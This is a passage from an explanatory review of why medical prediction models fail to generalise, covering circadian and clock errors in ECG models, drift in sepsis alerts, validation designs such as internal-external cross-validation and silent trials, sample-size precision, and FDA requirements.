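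Researchers would need genotypes, ECGs and heart scans from the same people to measure the effect of ancestry directly. UK Biobank has all three, but very few participants in Hughes and colleagues' test had LVSD, and fewer still of non-European ancestry would have had it.

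## What goes wrong when time of day, time zone or year changes?

Unlike a person's genotype, their ECG changes over the day because the heart's electrical activity follows a daily rhythm. Two recordings of the same healthy person on the same machine can therefore differ. A model that adjusts for this rhythm needs accurate recording times, but the times in clocks and databases are sometimes wrong. Treatments, patients and record-keeping also change over the years. These changes affect even polygenic scores, because turning a score into a probability requires an up-to-date baseline risk.

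A different time zone should not matter in itself, because people there mostly sleep and wake by local time. Minnesota and Novosibirsk are about half a day apart, but people who have an ECG at 10 a.m. local time in either place are at much the same point in their daily rhythm. Problems arise when the recorded time is not local time, or when a traveller's or night worker's daily rhythm does not match local time. Few studies have tested this directly, and the clearest one is about sleepiness in airline crew, not ECGs.

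### The heart's daily rhythm

The best evidence for a daily rhythm in the ECG concerns the QT interval. *Altered circadian rhythmicity of the QT interval predicts mortality* (van de Leur, du Pré and colleagues, 2024) analysed 237,555 ECGs recorded from 100,644 patients at a hospital in Utrecht between 1991 and 2021. Adjusted for age, sex and heart rate, the interval was longest around midnight. For a 60-year-old man with a heart rate of 60 beats per minute, it varied by 15 milliseconds over the day. The variation was greater in women and in younger people.

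The simple five-measurement formula for LVSD by Hughes and colleagues multiplies the heart-rate-corrected interval by 0.00673, so an extra 15 milliseconds would raise the predicted odds by about 11%, taking a predicted risk of 10% to 10.9%. If the patient's heart also beat ten times a minute more slowly at night, that would lower the odds by 18%, more than cancelling the increase.

In the Utrecht data, the median uncorrected QT interval was 388 milliseconds by day and 380 at night, because the patients recorded at night had faster heartbeats, which shorten the interval. Bazett's formula, a standard correction for heart rate, makes the night value 17 milliseconds longer than the day value, while Fridericia's formula makes it only 5 longer. Van de Leur and colleagues therefore built their own correction, which left almost no relation between the corrected interval and heart rate.

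Only 4.6% of the ECGs were recorded between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and nearly all of these came from patients on hospital wards, compared with 28% of daytime ECGs. The analysis used a separate baseline for each patient and excluded ECGs from emergency and intensive care, but illness or medication could still explain some of the apparent daily rhythm.

Other parts of the ECG also seem to vary with time of day. Lang, Krishna and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Surface Electrocardiograms*, averaged 3,896 normal ECGs from PTB-XL by hour of day and found changes in the height and timing of the waves. Most people in PTB-XL have only one ECG, so the averages for different hours come largely from different people.

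Recordings from wearable patches avoid that problem. Recent work used them to estimate ECG age, the age a network predicts from the ECG alone, every ten minutes. The participants had no history of atrial fibrillation and wore a patch for at least 48 hours. About half had an ECG age more than 0.6 years lower at night than during the day. Those without this drop tended to have a larger left atrium, a sign of strain on the heart, although only 122 participants had a heart scan. Repeat measurements agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), which implies that about a quarter of people would switch groups if measured again.

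In Utrecht, mortality was lowest among patients whose QT interval varied by about 10 milliseconds over the day, and higher among those whose interval varied much less or much more. A weakened or exaggerated daily rhythm may therefore be a sign of disease. Subtracting an average rhythm from everyone's ECG would preserve these differences between patients, but subtracting each patient's own rhythm would remove them.

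### What recordings from clinic hours leave out

About 74% of the Utrecht ECGs were recorded between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. If the QT interval follows a smooth daily wave that peaks at midnight, it varies by only about 2 milliseconds during those hours, out of a daily range of 15. A model developed on such recordings would learn almost nothing about this daily rhythm, as with any background factor that hardly varies in the development cohort. But a patient arriving at midnight would have a QT interval about 14 milliseconds longer than the clinic average.

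Adding night recordings from hospital records helps only partly, because the hour also reflects hospital routines and staff decisions. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, explain that staff usually take blood early in the morning so the results are ready for the ward round. A test at an unusual hour often means someone was worried about the patient. In some cases, the hour of a test predicts death better than its result does.

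A model that uses time of day as an input could learn this pattern and then fail at a hospital with a different routine. The pattern can also be mistaken for a biological effect. Researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock, but a later analysis traced it at least partly to more frequent testing of sicker patients.

Recording sick and healthy people at similar hours reduces this risk. *SweetDeep* (2025) describes a smartwatch model that screens for diabetes and takes the time of day as an input. For most hours, its developers had at least 50 recordings from people with diabetes and at least 50 from people without it.

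Not every model does worse at night. Some wearable blood pressure monitors need an initial cuff reading, usually taken by day. *Method-comparison study between a watch-like sensor and a cuff-based device* points out that a monitor that simply repeated this reading would do especially badly at night, when blood pressure normally falls. However, *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations*, a 2025 test of an optical monitor, found an average systolic error of 3.6 mmHg while patients were awake and 3.8 mmHg while they slept.

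### When the recorded time is wrong

Many databases store times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is the same everywhere. In January, 14:00 UTC is 9 a.m. in New York, 3 p.m. in Berlin and 11 p.m. in Tokyo. *Emerging Technologies for Assessing Physical Activity Behaviors in Space and Time* warns that errors arise when software treats UTC times as local. *LifeSnaps, a 4-month multi-modal dataset capturing unobtrusive snapshots of our lives* reports that a single Fitbit wristband exports some kinds of measurement in UTC and others in local time.

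The size of the resulting error is easy to derive. Suppose a measurement varies around its average by

m(t) = A cos(2π(t − φ)/24)

where t is the true hour, φ is the hour of the peak and the amplitude A is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. A model subtracts this rhythm but uses a clock that is Δ hours fast. The error that remains is

e(t) = A cos(2π(t − φ)/24) − A cos(2π(t + Δ − φ)/24)

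The identity cos a − cos b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) sin((b − a)/2) turns this into

e(t) = 2A sin(πΔ/24) · sin(2π(t − φ + Δ/2)/24)

The last factor never exceeds 1, so the error is at most 2A sin(πΔ/24). A slow clock gives an error of the same size. The table applies the formula to the QT interval, for which A is 7.5 milliseconds.

| Clock error | Possible cause | Largest error | QT interval |
|---|---|---|---|
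| 1 hour | Daylight saving | 0.26A | 2.0 ms |
| 4 hours | Travel across four zones | 1.00A | 7.5 ms |
| 5 hours | UTC read as New York winter time | 1.22A | 9.1 ms |
| 8 hours | UTC read as California winter time | 1.73A | 13.0 ms |
| 12 hours | Morning and evening confused | 2.00A | 15.0 ms |

Without correction, the error would never exceed A, so if the clock is wrong by more than four hours, correcting for the rhythm is worse than ignoring it. The same four-hour limit applies to the typical error over a whole day. These results assume a smooth rhythm and a model that simply subtracts it. A neural network could respond to a wrong time in other ways.

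One-hour errors are common enough to have disrupted research. In a British study of physical activity, daylight saving put the times from activity monitors and GPS devices off by an hour. *The Unanticipated Challenges Associated With Implementing an Observational Study Protocol* reports that the GPS software's correction option shifted all the times by an hour, including those recorded in winter. In hospitals, staff may have to change some clocks by hand, and *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* notes that nobody may know exactly when they changed each one. An hour makes little difference to the QT interval, but the same review says that daylight saving and travel have disrupted dosing by insulin pumps.

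Travel can also destroy data. *Analysis of Diurnal Variations in Heart Rate* reports that wristbands overwrote some recordings or left gaps when they adjusted to a new time zone. *Developing a Smartwatch-Based Healthcare Application* describes watches that update their time zone only through a paired phone or by hand.

Researchers using public hospital databases may be unable to check for such errors. Kervezee and colleagues explain that MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records, preserves the time of day but shifts the dates at random to protect patients' privacy. Some other databases give only the time since admission, so the hour of a test is unknown.

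Even the correct local time is only an approximate guide to a person's body clock. Spain and Poland use the same official time, but because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, the sun reaches its highest point about two hours later in western Spain than in eastern Poland. Daylight sets the body clock, but work and school follow official time, so people's body clocks in the two places probably differ by less than two hours.

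Individuals differ more than that. In *Generalizability of A Neural Network Model for Circadian Phase Prediction*, Stone, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measured a breakdown product of melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night. In 14 healthy people who kept their usual sleeping hours, it peaked at times ranging from about 2:20 to 6:20 a.m. If the rest of their rhythms differed by the same four hours, a correction that was right for the earliest person would be no better than no correction for the latest.

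### A sleep model that reads the clock

A model that identifies sleep stages from a single ECG lead shows how a clock input can cause problems. *Expert-level sleep staging* (Jones, Itti and Sheth, 2024) reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Besides the ECG, the network receives the time of day as an offset in days from the nearest midnight, so 6 p.m. is −0.25 and 6 a.m. is 0.25. Almost all the training recordings were made at night.

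The developers tested this input by changing the start times of the test recordings without changing the ECGs. The model's performance stayed about the same for start times within half a day of midnight but changed drastically beyond that. Moving a recording by exactly one day doesn't change the time on the clock, so it shouldn't have changed the result. But the network had not been trained on values such as 1.1 days and did not treat 1.1 as equivalent to 0.1.

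The developers plan to replace the number with a pair, cos(2πt) and sin(2πt), where t is the time in days. The pair repeats every 24 hours, so midnight always has the same values, but the network would still need daytime recordings to learn how sleep looks on an afternoon ECG. *SweetDeep* encodes time in a similar way.

The clock input may not have been worth including, because it added little accuracy on ordinary nights and created a new way for the model to fail. According to *More Information*, a page on the model's website, a version without the clock performed less than 1% worse, and the difference was not statistically significant.

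### Night shifts

Stone and colleagues tested a network on people whose sleep no longer matched their body clocks. The network used blue light and skin temperature, both recorded at the wrist, to estimate when the melatonin product would peak. They trained it on people who slept at night, including shift workers during periods of day and evening work, and then applied it to hospital staff after several night shifts in a row.

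| Method | Average error on day schedules | Average error on night shifts | Within 2 hours on night shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on day schedules | 63 minutes | 423 minutes | 0% |
| Network trained on night shifts | – | 143 minutes | 53% |
| Midpoint of sleep | 73 minutes | 427 minutes | 0% |
| Random guess from the normal range | 115 minutes | 150 minutes | 63% |

The original network was off by about seven hours on night shifts, much worse than guessing. People who sleep at night have their melatonin peak during sleep, so their sleep times are a good guide to their body clocks. On day schedules, the midpoint of sleep alone did about as well as the network. The night workers slept around midday, but their body clocks had mostly not shifted to match. Only two of the 19 had a melatonin peak during their daytime sleep, though the network usually predicted one there.

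Retraining on night-shift data reduced the average error by two-thirds, but the network was still hardly better than guessing. Nineteen people is a small group to train a network on, and their body clocks varied widely. The study does not show how well the network would work after a long flight, because it excluded volunteers outside the shift-work group who had recently crossed three or more time zones. But the network could fail in the same way for a traveller who goes to bed at local bedtime while their body clock is still on home time.

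### Flights across time zones

*Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* (Ingre, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2014) tested a model that predicts sleepiness from time awake, previous sleep and the body clock. In the study, 136 airline crew members rated their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale 8,040 times, including 2,296 times outside their home time zone.

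Assuming that the body clock switches to local time immediately fitted the ratings worse than assuming that it stays on home time. The best fit came from assuming that it closes about 30% of the remaining gap each day, although rates from 15% to 45% fitted nearly as well.

If the body clock closes 30% of the remaining gap each day, someone who flies across eight time zones would still be 5.6 hours out of step with local time after one day and 3.9 hours after two. On arrival, a model that used local time would make an error of up to 1.73A, while home time would still be right. After about two days, both would be wrong by roughly four hours, and from then on local time would be the better choice. This may explain why home time suited airline crew, who often fly back before their bodies have adapted.

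The choice made little practical difference, however. The typical error was 1.405 points with an immediate switch, 1.395 with home time and 1.391 with gradual adjustment. Ingre and colleagues also chose the 30% rate using the same ratings they tested it on. The study measured how sleepy people felt, so it does not show how an ECG changes after a flight.

Other studies provide only indirect evidence. *Analysis of Diurnal Variations in Heart Rate* followed volunteers after time changes of 6 to 12 hours and found that the daily low point of heart rate did not always adjust at the same speed as sleep, so a single correction for jet lag may not suit every measurement. *Optimal adjustment of the human circadian clock in the real world* applied a body-clock model to movement data from 122 app users on five continents. The model's estimates of body-clock time differed between time zones by about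 as much as local time did, but these users had not travelled for at least a week, and nobody measured their actual body clocks.

Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving out travel data. *Digital Health*, a study of wearable sensors, excluded days in other time zones from its analysis of daily rhythms. *Around the world in 1.5 million nights* (Walch, 2025) discusses a much larger dataset, with sleep records from 64,847 trips by people wearing a sensor ring. These records describe how travel affects sleep, and could also help researchers test models of the body clock.

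### Telling morning from afternoon by brain waves

If a network could estimate the time of day from the body's signals, a wrong clock would matter less. Shigemoto, Shimizu and Natsume (2026), in *Predicting Performance in Working Memory During the Waking Period*, trained a network to classify recordings of brain activity as coming from 8–9 a.m. or 3–4 p.m. Five students aged 19 or 20 did memory tasks at both times. The paper calls these times "time zones", but all the students were in the same place.

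The network was right for 81% to 86% of the test recordings when the researchers split the data at random. When they held out all of one participant's recordings at a time, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for the version that used the strength of different brain waves. For the version that used the raw signal, accuracy was 19% for one participant in one task.

The random division made the test too easy. The researchers had cut the signal into one-second pieces that began a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring pieces shared 90% of their data, and a test piece could be almost identical to one in the training data. The network may also have learned what each student's morning and afternoon recordings looked like, including small differences in electrode position. An accuracy of 19% suggests that this participant's recordings changed in the opposite direction to the others'.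 Five people are too few to show whether brain activity contains a common sign of the time of day, but the network did not learn one that worked for new people.

### Changes over the years

Models can also become outdated at the hospital where they were developed. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for sepsis, delirium and sudden kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers trained the models on records up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on later records up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, but the sepsis model raised more and more alerts at one of them, a community hospital.

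| Sepsis model, community hospital | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

Sepsis was equally common in 2018 and 2021. Even if the model had caught every case, at most 14% of the patients with an alert in 2018, and 10% in 2021, could have had sepsis. The researchers suspect that alerts increased because patients' records contained more observations each year. But longer records alone cannot explain the rise, because records also grew at the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, where the share of patients with a sepsis alert stayed at about 13%.

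Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. This may reflect how the diagnoses were recorded more than any change in the patients. The researchers identified kidney injury from laboratory values but used discharge codes for sepsis and delirium, and coding habits can change. They found no significant loss in the models' usefulness for decisions. Several of the researchers work for the health-software company Dedalus.

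The pandemic caused a faster change in the United States. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after them. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so those who remained were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, the fall in patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the increase came from a 43% rise in alerts.

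The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis, which needs different treatment from COVID-19. At the German community hospital, by contrast, the rise in alerts began before the pandemic.

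Some recent tests of models that use heart signals cover much shorter periods. *LubDubDecoder* (2025) describes a system that measures the time between heartbeats through earphones. Its median error was 0.5% after one day, five days and two weeks. *Vib2ECG* (2026) tested a network that reconstructs an ECG from chest vibrations. The researchers trained it on one day's recordings and tested it on later days at about the same hour, which kept the daily rhythm from distorting the comparison. The errors varied from day to day without a steady trend.

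These results do not rule out slow changes over many years. Between 1991 and 2021, for example, the Utrecht hospital used several versions of the software that measures the QT interval, and a new version could shift the predictions of any model that relies on its measurements.

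## Which validation designs detect a failure to generalise?

A validation study can reveal a failure only if the test data differ from the development data in whatever causes that failure. Testing on new patients from the same hospital will not show that a network relies on the type of ECG machine, and testing on new people from the same country will not reveal population stratification. Tests on data that differ more from the development data are generally stronger, but they cost more and are not always the best way to find a particular fault.

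### Tests within the development data

The simplest design is to shuffle all the records, build the model on perhaps 80% of them and test it on the rest. This shows whether the model has just memorised its training records. But many patients have several ECGs, and a random split puts recordings of the same person in both sets. If every patient has three, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the patient in a test recording also appears in the training set. The model can then do well on the test by recognising the person. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, calls this kind of overlap data leakage.

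Splitting the data by patient puts all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. A neural network that guessed the time of day from brain waves did much worse once researchers split its data this way. For polygenic scores, the equivalent precaution is to test only on people who were not in the GWAS and, preferably, are not close relatives of anyone who was. A split by patient still leaves the same machines, referral habits and record-keeping in both sets, so it cannot show whether a model depends on them.

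In a small study, the result of a single split also depends on which patients are in the test set. Bootstrapping uses all the patients instead of splitting them. Researchers draw patients at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original dataset. On average, the sample contains about 63% of the patients, some of them more than once. The researchers build a new model on this sample and measure its AUROC on both the sample and the original dataset. The difference estimates how much a model's AUROC is inflated when it is tested on the data used to build it. They average this difference over a few hundred samples and subtract it from the original model's AUROC. If the original AUROC is 0.82 and the average difference is 0.03, the corrected AUROC is 0.79.

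The correction works only if the researchers repeat every step of development in each bootstrap sample, including the choice of predictors, and PROBAST+AI includes a question about whether they did. For a large neural network, a few hundred repetitions may require too much computation. Even a perfect bootstrap corrects only for overfitting, the learning of chance patterns in one dataset. If northerners in a GWAS were better fed than southerners, the same difference will be present in every bootstrap sample.

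### Later patients and other places

Researchers can also build a model on records up to a certain date and test it on later ones from the same hospital. This design suits changes over the years and is easy to run because the hospital already has the data. The AUROC alone can miss these changes, though. At the German community hospital, the sepsis model's AUROC barely moved while its alerts became more common every year. Reporting each quarter or year separately makes such a trend visible. Testing on later records cannot show how the model would perform with a machine or a type of patient that the hospital has never had.

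Testing a model at another hospital can detect a failure to generalise, but this depends on which hospital the researchers choose, since two hospitals in the same group may use the same equipment. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, so the patients in them may not represent those the model will be used on. Their main example is the sepsis model sold by Epic. The company reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. The company's results were a poor guide to the model's performance elsewhere, although some of the gap may come from differences in how the studies defined sepsis and timed the predictions.

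Testing a model in another country, or in another kind of care, usually changes the most conditions at once. The Russian test of the Mayo Clinic model, for example, revealed a problem with the cut-off that had not appeared in tests at Mayo. But when ancestry, equipment, severity of disease and quality of diagnosis all change together, it is hard to tell why a model did poorly. A good result is more informative. When a Korean model did well in Kenya, none of the many differences between the two countries can have harmed it much, unless other differences made the task easier.

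### Hidden test sets and silent trials

An external test is less informative if developers can try several versions of a model on it and report the best. Suppose eight versions are equally good, and chance errors in their measured AUROCs are independent with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured AUROC will then exceed the true value by about 0.04 on average. In practice the overestimate is smaller because all the versions are tested on the same patients, so their errors are correlated.

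A third party can prevent developers from tuning their models to the test data by keeping the data private and running the developers' programs itself, as the organisers of the PhysioNet Challenge did. This works less well if developers can submit many times and see each score. Keeping the data private also does not make the patients more varied, so if they all came from one hospital, the test cannot show how well a model performs at others.

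In a silent trial, a hospital that plans to use a model runs it on live data without showing doctors the output. Staff later compare the output with the patients' diagnoses. Youssef and colleagues recommend a silent trial before every deployment, after a test on the hospital's past records if it has them. The trial tests the model on data from the hospital's own machines and clocks, including problems such as missing values that researchers may have removed from a published dataset. If the software rejected many of the hospital's ECGs, as Carter and colleagues found in New York, staff would notice within days, without needing any heart scans.

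Accuracy is hard to measure because doctors order echocardiograms mainly for patients they already suspect of having heart disease. Suppose 1,000 patients have an ECG and 100 of them also have an echocardiogram. Twenty of those 100 have left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD), and the model flagged 17 of the 20, so its sensitivity appears to be 85%. If another ten of the 900 unscanned patients have LVSD and the model flagged only four of them, its true sensitivity is 21/30, or 70%. Scanning a random sample of the 900 could reveal this, but 100 extra scans would find only about one case.

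A silent trial also cannot show whether doctors would act on the output or whether patients would benefit. Youssef and colleagues note that researchers rarely carry out the studies needed to find out. Once the alerts are on, accuracy becomes harder to measure, because a correct warning that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm.

### Leaving out one site at a time

Researchers whose data already come from many sites can test a model at a "new" site many times over. The method is called internal-external cross-validation:

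1. Leave out all the data from one site.
2. Build the model from scratch on the other sites.
3. Test it at the site left out, and record its discrimination and calibration.
4. Repeat until every site has been left out once.
5. Pool the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates both the average performance and how much true performance varies between sites.
6. Calculate a prediction interval, the range in which performance at a new site will probably fall.

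The prediction interval is

m ± t √(τ² + SE²)

Here m is the pooled average, SE is its standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of true performance between sites. For a 95% interval, t is about 2 if there are many sites and larger if there are few. The confidence interval for the average depends only on SE, which shrinks as researchers add sites. The prediction interval never becomes narrower than about ±2τ, because performance at the next site will differ from the average even if the average is known precisely.

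*Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models* (Takada, Nijman and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 871,687 people aged 55 or over in 225 English general practices, of whom 43,987 (about 5%) developed heart failure. The practices' patients differed considerably, with the typical patient's predicted rate of heart failure varying about threefold between the practices with the lowest and highest average predictions.

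The table shows the results for one of the models, a simple regression on age, sex, smoking, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, body mass index, cholesterol and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). The c-statistic here is a version of the AUROC for outcomes that develop over time.

| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new practice |
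|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.808 | 0.804–0.812 | 0.756–0.852 |
| O:E ratio at five years | 0.950 | 0.922–0.977 | 0.640–1.408 |
| Calibration slope | 1.023 | 1.007–1.039 | 0.833–1.214 |

For the O:E ratio, Takada and colleagues pooled the logarithms, so m is ln 0.950, or −0.051. SE is 0.015, τ is 0.200 and t is about 1.97. The prediction interval is −0.051 ± 0.395, or about 0.64 to 1.41 as a ratio. If patients have an average predicted risk of 10%, their actual risk would be about 6.4% in a practice at the lower end and 14% at the upper end. The confidence interval doesn't show this variation between practices because it covers only the average ratio, which suggests that the model overestimates risk by about 5%.

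A single external test could easily have missed the problem. If the ratios are log-normally distributed, about 37% of practices have a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, and the model would look well calibrated in any of them. In about 20%, the ratio is below 0.75 or above 1.25.

The width of the prediction interval depends heavily on the number of sites. If the average and the spread had been the same but the data had come from four large hospitals, the standard error would be about 0.10 and t would be 4.3. The prediction interval would then run from 0.36 to 2.5, which is too wide to be useful. With ten hospitals, it would run from 0.59 to 1.54.

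Internal-external cross-validation can also change which model looks best. A model with curved effects and interactions had almost the same average c-statistic (0.806) as the simpler version, with 66 coefficients instead of 8, but its prediction interval for the O:E ratio was wider (0.572 to 1.530). Takada and colleagues also analysed a trial of 16,280 stroke patients from 14 countries. In the bootstrap, models with more predictors discriminated better. Internal-external cross-validation showed that the extra predictors also made discrimination vary more from place to place, which the bootstrap could not have revealed.

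The prediction interval for heart failure applies to other practices like these 225, which all contributed to one English research database. It does not cover a hospital in Nigeria, or even the same practices today, since the patients entered the study between 2000 and 2010. The records also had large gaps, with cholesterol missing for 72% of people. The researchers filled in estimated values without allowing for non-linear effects or interactions, which may have favoured the simpler models, although the stroke data had few gaps and gave similar results.

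### Tests for particular causes

If two hospitals each have enough data, researchers can train the same kind of model at both and test each model at both. Suppose the model trained at hospital A has an AUROC of 0.90 there and 0.80 at hospital B. If the model trained at B also has an AUROC of 0.80 at B, then B's patients are probably harder to classify or its diagnoses less reliable. If it has an AUROC of 0.90, B's ECGs contain information that A's model did not use. An ordinary external test of A's model would give 0.80 in both cases. Yagi and colleagues used this design, which works best if the hospitals supply similar amounts of training data.

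For polygenic scores, researchers can replace ancestry labels with bins of genetic distance. For each test participant, the distance is

d = √[(z₁ − c₁)² + (z₂ − c₂)² + …]

The z's are the person's positions on the principal components and the c's are the averages of the GWAS sample. The researchers sort people by d, divide them into equal-sized bins and test the score in each. Comparing the average score with the average trait in each bin also reveals shifts that R² would miss. This design includes people who fit no ancestry label and can show a decline in accuracy among people who share a label. But environments may also change with genetic distance, so a decline does not prove that genetic differences caused it.

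The bins have to be large. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with the trait, its R² is 0.09, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05 in a bin of 500 people and ±0.015 in a bin of 5,000.

Researchers can check whether an ECG model's performance varies with time of day by grouping its test results by the local hour of recording and calculating discrimination and calibration for each group. Patients recorded at night are often sicker, so it is better to compare noon and midnight recordings of the same people. If the model uses the time as an input, researchers can more easily change the recorded times and run it again. The sleep-staging model was tested this way. If the predictions change a lot, a wrong clock could cause harm.

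The table gives the cheapest design likely to detect each failure. Most of these designs use data that researchers or hospitals already have.

| Failure | Cheapest design | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Bins of genetic distance in an existing biobank; for ECG models, results by recorded group within one hospital | Accuracy falls, or predictions shift away from outcomes |
| Population stratification | Comparison of siblings | Accuracy falls by more than siblings' shared DNA explains |
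| ECG machine | Leaving out one make of machine at a time; if there is only one make, a test at a hospital with another | Lower AUROC, shifted outputs or rejected recordings |
| Case mix | Internal-external cross-validation across existing sites or departments | Wide prediction interval |
| Clock | Changing the recorded times and running the model again | Predictions change although the ECGs have not |
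| Drift over the years | Later periods at the same site | Calibration or the number of alerts changes |

These tests are suited to checking for a fault that someone already suspects. A silent trial is more likely to reveal a fault that nobody thought of, such as an incompatible filter setting.

### Why the number of cases matters

A validation study can include thousands of people and still be too small, because when a disease is rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of people who have it. For an AUROC of A measured on n cases and a much larger number of non-cases, a standard approximation is

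SE² ≈ [2A²/(1 + A) − A²] / n

If A is 0.85, the square bracket is 0.0586. The table applies the formula, along with similar ones for sensitivity and the O:E ratio.

| Cases | AUROC of 0.85 | Sensitivity of 85% | O:E ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.09 | ±14 points | 0.68–1.48 |
| 100 | ±0.05 | ±7 points | 0.82–1.22 |
| 400 | ±0.02 | ±3.5 points | 0.91–1.10 |

A study of 1,000 people with 300 cases would measure this AUROC to within ±0.03, compared with about ±0.09 for a study of 10,000 people with 30 cases.

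Finding 100 people with LVSD would take about 1,300 patients at Mayo, nearly 17,000 people in the Russian population study and more than 180,000 of the Korean health-check clients. Researchers can reduce these numbers by testing everyone known to have the disease and only a sample of the others. The AUROC, sensitivity and specificity remain valid if both groups are representative, but researchers must correct the positive predictive value and the calibration for the real frequency of the disease.

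Comparing performance between groups requires even more cases. With 100 cases at each of two hospitals, the difference between their AUROCs has a margin of about ±0.07, so a real drop of 0.05 would usually not be statistically significant. Subgroups can also be very small. If cases were spread over the day like the Utrecht ECGs, a study with 200 cases would have only about nine between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Finding no significant difference between day and night would then be little evidence that the model performs equally well at both times.

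### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 standard by Collins and colleagues, covers what researchers should report, not how they should test a model. They should give the number and location of the centres, the dates of data collection, and any differences between the development and test data in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome. They should show how important predictors are distributed in both datasets, and give performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. If they examined how performance varied between hospitals or countries, they should report that too. The standard also requires them to justify the sample size but sets no minimum.

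A paper can therefore follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still describe a weak test. PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues, is meant for judging the test itself. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. Several of the evaluation questions concern the problems that make a random split misleading. Reviewers check whether the participants were representative, the sample was large enough, training data leaked into the test data, and the researchers assessed calibration as well as discrimination. Reviewers also judge separately whether the participants, predictors and outcome match the intended use, since a study of hospital patients could be free of bias and still be irrelevant to a screening programme.

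Both tools depend on researchers describing their methods. The review *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used an older version of PROBAST because so many studies did not mention calibration or precautions against leakage. Its reviewers thought a full assessment with the new version would mostly have measured missing information. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) introduces a scoring system for comparing how completely studies in different fields report their models.

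### What American regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI models as medical devices. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly through a route called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Under 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, including in performance tests.

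The FDA's most detailed advice on diversity is still a draft. Issued in January 2025, it proposes that the labelling of an AI device should describe the study sites, sample size and demographics of the development data, and the sites and sample size of the validation data. The labelling should also report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and type of equipment, with confidence intervals for all estimates. Devices that take input from other machines should come with a list of compatible machines or specifications and, where relevant, acceptable recording settings. A hospital could use this list to check whether its own filters are suitable before buying an ECG model.

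These recommendations would not legally bind manufacturers, even in final form. The FDA has made finalising them one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Other guidance covers manufacturers that want advance permission to update a device. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary of the December 2024 version, test data should represent the intended patients and settings, and should generally come from "multiple sites" other than those that supplied the training data. This in effect recommends external validation, although two sites could be enough.

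Some binding rules apply to particular types of device. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210* reproduces the rule for software that predicts a patient's cardiovascular condition, which requires manufacturers to state the expected performance in all intended populations and settings, and the age, gender and race or ethnicity of the patients in the clinical validation. This information is useful to buyers, but requiring manufacturers to disclose that nearly all the patients were White does not oblige them to test other groups. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* gives special requirements for ECG software designed to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

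The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly assesses a device at one point in time, before it goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing debate about whether the FDA needs new powers to monitor devices in use. Congress has told the agency to report on the question, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice.

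### Should every hospital test its own models?

Youssef and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace external validation with recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests a model before using it and keeps testing it afterwards. An external test supports claims about one group of patients at one place and time, but companies sell the same model across countries. Many models also use inputs that depend on how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They would therefore question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

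The argument for local checks is strongest for models based on hospital records. ECG models depend less on local routines, and several have done well at hospitals not involved in their training, but machine settings and the choice of cut-off still vary between hospitals. The heart-failure study also supports local checks, since a model that performed well on average was badly calibrated in many individual practices.

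Youssef and colleagues argue that a hospital should run its own test even if a model has already worked in a similar population. They say that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and procedures.

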